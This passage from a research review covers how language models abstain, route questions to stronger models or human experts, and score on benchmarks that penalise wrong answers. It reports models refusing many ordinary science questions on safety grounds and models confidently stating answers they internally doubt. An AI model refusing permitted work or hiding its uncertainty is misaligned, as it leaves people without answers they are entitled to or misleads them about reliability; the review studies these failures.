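GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning got 92.0% of 5,000 MATH problems right for $40.00. The router got 92.1% right for $12.56, which is 69% less. It sent 40% of the problems to Qwen2.5-Math 7B and about 1% to GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning.

However, most of that saving is available without a router. GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning got 91.4% right for $11.78. With a larger λ, the router got 91.7% right for $10.35, about 12% less. On GSM8K, the router cost slightly more than using Qwen2.5-Math 7B for everything and was no more accurate. On AIME 2025, it matched the best option's accuracy for $1.13 instead of $1.74, but that test has only 30 problems.

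A router with perfect predictions of which options would succeed would have reached 95.7% on MATH for $6.44. The remaining gap comes mainly from the probes' mistakes, since both routers use the same selection rule and differ only in their predictions.

Routers can also use difficulty explicitly. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RouteAlign*, trained a small model to label each request with one of four difficulty levels and a mixture of ten skills, such as reasoning and data analysis. Their system compares these labels with the past results of 13 models. It scored 1.4 to 2.2 points higher than RouteLLM, an established router, at about 1% higher cost. The most useful evidence was each model's results on similar past tasks, and that part of the system uses skills but not difficulty.

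### A worked example of the cost

Suppose a small model has a chance p of being right, a stronger one has a chance q, and asking the stronger model costs c points. With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, answering is worth (1 + L)p − L, and sending the question on is worth (1 + L)q − L − c. Sending it on is therefore better than answering when

q − p > c / (1 + L).

If a right answer is worth 10 cents and a wrong one costs 40 cents, L is 4. At the prices above, GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning costs about 0.8 cents per MATH problem, or 0.08 points. Sending the question on is then better than answering directly if the stronger model is more than 1.6 percentage points more likely to be right. But it also has to beat abstaining, which is worth 0, so the stronger model's probability of being right, q, must be above 0.816.

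| Small model's chance | Stronger model's chance | Value of answering | Value of sending on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 0.75 | 0.72 | Answer |
| 70% | 92% | −0.50 | 0.52 | Send on |
| 40% | 70% | −2.00 | −0.58 | Abstain |

In the last row, the stronger model is much better than the small one, but a system that passes it every low-confidence question and always releases its reply would still lose points. Letting the stronger model abstain too would help if it can identify which of its answers are wrong.

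The delay in consulting a larger model can matter more than the price. Chuang and colleagues give the example of a language model on a Mars rover, which should almost never consult a larger model on Earth because doing so would be too slow and expensive.

### Handing questions to people

The same calculation applies when the stronger party is a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all mistakes are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, a system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. The decision depends on the expert's chance of being right on that particular case. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient may be right about a case that looks ambiguous in the records.

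One method is to train the model first, estimate its confidence and the expert's, and use the answer of whichever is more confident. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a model trained this way can't adapt to the expert. Suppose 60 of 100 cases are type A and 40 are type B, and the expert gets every type A case right. A small model trained on everything might get 70% of each type right, so together they would get 60 + 28 = 88 right. If training focused on type B and the model got 95% of those right, the total would be 98, even if the model were useless on type A.

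To train the model and the deferral decision together, they treat "defer" as one more label the model can choose. For each training example, the loss is

−log P(correct label) − e × log P(defer),

where e is 1 if the expert was right on that example and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best deferral rule. If the most likely label has a 70% chance of being right and the expert a 90% chance, the model learns to give them probabilities of 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so it defers.

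This theory is about choosing from a fixed list of labels, and Mozannar and Sontag tested it on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, often with simulated experts. They mention content moderation at Facebook as a real use of the idea, where an algorithm filters posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. Their experiments don't measure how well this works with real staff and a growing queue.

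Reviewers' time is limited, so a system often can't hand over every question that would benefit. Sending the questions with the lowest model confidence is a poor way to choose. With L = 4, suppose the model has a 20% chance of answering one question correctly and a reviewer has an 82% chance, while on a second question the model has a 70% chance and the reviewer 98%. If no reviewer is available, the system should abstain on both. Before counting the reviewer's time, review adds 0.1 points on average for the first question and 0.9 for the second, so the reviewer should take the second, even though the model is more confident about it. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends the theory to several experts with a budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends it to experts that vary.

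Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when an answer looks plausible. Suppose half of the answers a reviewer receives are wrong, and the reviewer approves all the right ones and corrects every mistake they notice. If they miss 10% of the wrong answers, 5% of the final answers are wrong, and each review is worth 0.75 points before the cost of their time. If they miss 40%, which is at the upper end of what Zhou and colleagues' participants typically missed, 20% of the final answers are wrong and the review is worth nothing, so the operator would save money by abstaining.

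## How well learned abstention holds up on new questions and in current models

Researchers mostly tested the methods above on small models, using questions similar to those in the training data. Broader benchmarks include more kinds of questions and the leading commercial models.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench*, from researchers at Meta, combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six types, along with answerable ones. In one unanswerable question, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say how much the dog weighs. Seventeen of the datasets already existed, and the researchers made the other three by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems.

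| Type | Why the model should abstain | Could a better model answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | No |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | No, but it could point out the mistake |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a person's viewpoint | No |
| Underspecified context | The background omits a necessary fact | No |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user is asking | No |
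| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Yes, with newer data or a search tool |

The two underspecified types concern missing information. Only the stale questions depend on which model is answering, and on those the model lacks recent facts rather than skill.

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Llama 3.1 8B judges whether each reply is an abstention, and it was correct on about 88% of a hand-labelled sample. If its errors are equally common in both directions, a true abstention rate of 90% would be measured as about 80% and a true rate of 10% as about 20%, so models would look more alike than they are.

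Recall varied from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models of 8 and 405 billion parameters. Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, showed an average drop in abstention of 24% compared with the ordinary models they were made from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. Giving s1.1 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning instead of 512 improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

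The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. This is fairly encouraging for training, because teaching a model to act on a signal it already has should be easier than creating the signal.

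The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, all now obsolete. Both reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides better evidence of that effect because its developers released a version of the model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct results, then reduced abstention, as one would expect when abstaining earns no reward.

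A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without causing many unnecessary abstentions. AbstentionBench suggests that a prompt is unlikely to fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

### How current models score

AA-Omniscience is closer to the problem of questions beyond a model's ability, because all its questions have answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models cannot use tools and are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

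A language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The overall score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

An incorrect answer thus loses as much as a correct one gains, which makes the answer threshold 0.5. Partial answers and abstentions score nothing.

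This rule changes the ranking of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus. The shares of wrong answers in the next table are calculated from the published accuracy and either the overall score or the error rate on questions the model did not get right. The last three columns give the score under different penalties.

| | Right | Wrong | No penalty | 1-point penalty | 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 39 | −10 | −109 |
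| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 36 | 5 | −58 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 leads when wrong answers carry no penalty, but Claude overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 0.16 points. Above about 1.15 points, abstaining on every question scores higher than either model.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The table below combines the 2025 result for Claude 4.1 Opus with results from later leaderboards. The last two columns could be off by a few points, especially the final one, because they are calculated from rounded scores.

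| Model | Version of the test | Right | Score | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Original | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

On the original test, Fable 5.1 got nearly twice as many questions right as Claude 4.1 Opus. But when Fable 5.1 didn't know the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one. Its higher score therefore came from knowing more, not from abstaining better. The questions a more knowledgeable model still misses may be harder to recognise as unknown, which could explain some of the difference in wrong answers.

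Accuracy and overall score continued to rank models differently. On one Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but ranked third by overall score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. On a later one, Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score by one point.

The latest leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, puts Fable 5.2 first in both. But with a nine-point penalty per wrong answer, its answers would score −29, worse than abstaining on everything. Fable 5.2 was not told of such a penalty, and might abstain more if it were. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, at 4%. A model with that rate and only 50% accuracy would give wrong answers to 2% of all questions, and would outscore Fable 5.2 at any penalty above about 2.9 points.

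A model can have a low error rate of this kind without being useful, since one that always abstains has a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the earlier leaderboard with GPT-6 Astra, at 1%.

### SimpleQA and system cards

SimpleQA also separates right answers, wrong answers and questions not attempted. Its two usual measures are accuracy and the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. With R right answers, A attempts and N questions, the F-score simplifies to

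F = 2R / (N + A).

Answering one more question raises a model's expected F-score roughly when the probability of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. Since the F-score cannot exceed 1, a model never needs to be more than 50% sure for an answer to improve its expected score. A high F-score is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to use where mistakes are serious.

Zhang and colleagues used the same formula to evaluate their search agents. Their preferred setting of AWA-RL scored 0.585, compared with 0.540 for a constant abstention reward of 0.8. At that F-score, answering a question with only a 30% chance of being right is still expected to raise the score. If each wrong answer lost four points, the agent trained with the constant reward would average −0.11 points per question and the AWA-RL agent −0.59, both worse than always abstaining.

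SimpleQA Verified is Google's revision of SimpleQA. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, the model answered 70.2% of the revised test's questions correctly. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the rest it got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

Developers' own reports show that newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, so if that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional wrong answers slightly outnumbered the additional right ones. Anthropic's assessment of another model, Opus 5, reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. As with the reasoning models in AbstentionBench,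 the answers didn't tell users about the uncertainty.

The chapter on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists only one test, which measures performance on cases that users had flagged. Testing on real conversations is more realistic than testing on trivia, but this test leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

### What abstention costs in right answers

Abstaining raises a model's score when the penalty for a wrong answer, relative to the credit for a right one, exceeds the number of right answers lost per wrong answer avoided. Random abstention provides a baseline for this ratio. If a model gets 60% of questions right and 40% wrong, declining questions at random loses 1.5 right answers for each wrong one avoided.

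The table applies this to results from several approaches. The trained models are compared with similar models that nearly always answer.

| Model and method | Questions | Share of wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided | The same, declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offered an option to abstain | SimpleQA, multiple choice | 63% | 1.47 | 1.75 |
| GPT-5, abstaining when two answers disagree | SimpleQA | 68% | 0.23 | 1.11 |
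| LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning with refusals | ParaRel | 82% | 1.07 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward (TruthRL) | Four factual sets, no documents | 68% | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | Natural Questions | 62% | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | BioASQ | 72% | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AWA-RL | Multi-step search questions | 36% | 0.15 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, REIN | MATH | 33% | 0.02 | 1.05 |

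Every method did better than declining at random, though GPT-4o, which was not trained to decline, did only slightly better. A method can lose few correct answers by declining only the questions it is least likely to get right, as REIN did, so this loss is informative only alongside the share of errors avoided.

The comparison between methods is rough because the models and questions differ. On easier questions, a model gets more answers right to begin with, so a method that makes it abstain can lose more right answers.

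### New subjects, formats and languages

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) showed early on, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, that models abstain less reliably when questions differ from their training data. They tested a model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages on mixtures of familiar questions and questions from five other datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. By abstaining when its probability for an answer fell below a cutoff, it could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy.

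They then trained a separate component, called a calibrator, to predict the model's errors. Its training data included unfamiliar questions from a different dataset than the one used in the test. This raised coverage to 56% at the same accuracy, so training on some unfamiliar questions helps even if they differ from the ones users later ask.

Later results are mixed. RLSR kept a small lead in AURC on other subjects after training on mathematics, but Terven and colleagues' trained checker scored lower than always abstaining when they moved it from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. KARL did better on biomedical questions than on the kind it trained on, both in accuracy and in right answers lost per error avoided. Changing the question format can hurt performance as much as changing the subject. Yang and colleagues found that their model rarely declined multiple-choice questions it couldn't answer.

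Training a model to decline unanswerable questions doesn't reliably teach it to decline answerable ones that are too hard for it. Zhang and colleagues mixed unanswerable questions into the reinforcement learning of their search agents and rewarded only correct results. These are the results on ordinary test questions.

| Starting point | Unanswerable questions in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
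|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 47.2% | 52.3% | 0.5% |
| Original model | 20% | 42.5% | 28.2% | 29.3% |
| Original model | 30% | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% |
| Fine-tuned on searches first | 0% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned on searches first | 30% | 55.7% | 42.5% | 1.8% |

With the same share of unanswerable questions, one agent abstained on more than half of the test and the other answered nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues call this approach unpredictable, which seems fair. The 20% mixture did work quite well for the original model, though, avoiding about five wrong answers for each right one lost.

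Putting refusals into the fine-tuning examples gave steadier results. When 20% of the example searches ended in a refusal, the agent abstained on 13.1% of test questions. Its correct answers fell from 53.0% to 51.2%, and its wrong answers fell from 47.0% to 35.7%. But raising the share of refusals to 30% lowered abstention to 10.7%, so a developer could not control the agent's caution by adjusting that share.

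The best signal for predicting failure can also change with the subject. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict in some domains than in others, even when they used the most informative self-rating for each type of task. A cutoff that works well in one subject may therefore work badly in another. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether models have a general ability to judge their own performance or separate abilities for separate tasks.

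There is less evidence about abstention across languages. One test, ECLeKTic, uses questions in 12 languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when they were collected. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of incorrect answers of the models tested, at 12.1%, and tended to express uncertainty instead of guessing. This is encouraging, but a model with a low error rate may still answer fewer questions in some languages than in others. For example, it could avoid mistakes in Swahili mainly by declining most Swahili questions.

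Zhang and colleagues warn of this risk with AWA-RL, which encourages a model to abstain where it usually fails. Models tend to do worse on minority cultures and less common languages, so people asking about those subjects could get "not enough information" much more often than other users.

### What can distort the results

A grader that rejects valid answers distorts scores more when wrong answers carry a penalty. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores 40. If an exact-match grader rejects 15 of the right answers because of their wording, the score falls to 10 and the apparent selective risk rises from 25% to 44%. A second model that declined those 15 questions but otherwise gave the same answers would score 25, beating the first only because the grader had fewer right answers to reject.

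Language-model graders reduce this problem. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than three other models they tried.

Leaving out the always-abstain baseline can make poor results look good. When AA-Omniscience first appeared, a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation of their scoring, but with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it also shows that 33 of the 36 models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. In AbstentionBench, always abstaining would give perfect recall, so recall should be reported with a measure of unnecessary abstention. The researchers calculated such a measure but focused on recall because the models rarely abstained unnecessarily.

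The choice of questions also affects the scores. Jackson and colleagues used leading models' results to make sure their questions were hard enough, so a model's error rate is probably higher on AA-Omniscience than on the questions people usually ask. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. Fable 5.2's score of 67 on the new version therefore can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's 43 on the old one.

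Averages can also hide failures on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests easy questions separately and measures how often a model gets them right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). This standard is demanding, because a model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 90% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Still, even the best model was not completely reliable on questions chosen to be easy, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find a level of difficulty low enough for a model to be trusted.

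Models may also have seen test questions during training. A model that has memorised an answer is both confident and correct, so its abstention can look better on the test than on new questions. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing public questions with private ones across 86 models. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the average model did 0.2 points worse on the public questions. Leaks therefore don't seem to have inflated the results in general, though the average could hide one or two models that benefited. Many of the training studies, however, use public datasets such as TriviaQA, whose answers have been online for years.

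Safety refusals can be mistaken for abstentions due to lack of ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions and the tester passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. The GPQA Diamond score was 93.18% with this fallback and 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures. A test that treated the refusals as abstentions would make the model seem to know little graduate-level science but recognize its limits well. The top AA-Omniscience results for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also come from runs with a fallback, so they describe a combination of models.

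### How people respond when a system abstains

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tested how deferral affects the people who take over, using a system that handed them uncertain cases from conservation data. Participants' accuracy improved significantly when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. An interface that shows users the model's rejected answer may therefore lose some of the benefit of deferring. However, the task was classification, and people might react differently to a chatbot.

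Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to AI answers that express doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with first-person expressions of uncertainty, participants trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, but their own answers were more accurate. They still accepted some of the system's wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

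Lower trust is not necessarily a bad result, since the people in that study had been trusting the system too much. Liu and colleagues cite research in which users judged a model's accuracy better when the model expressed its confidence faithfully. In one such study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' usual answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more likely to be right. A developer who trains a model to abstain on its weakest questions may therefore also need to shorten or reword the explanations for answers that are only moderately reliable.
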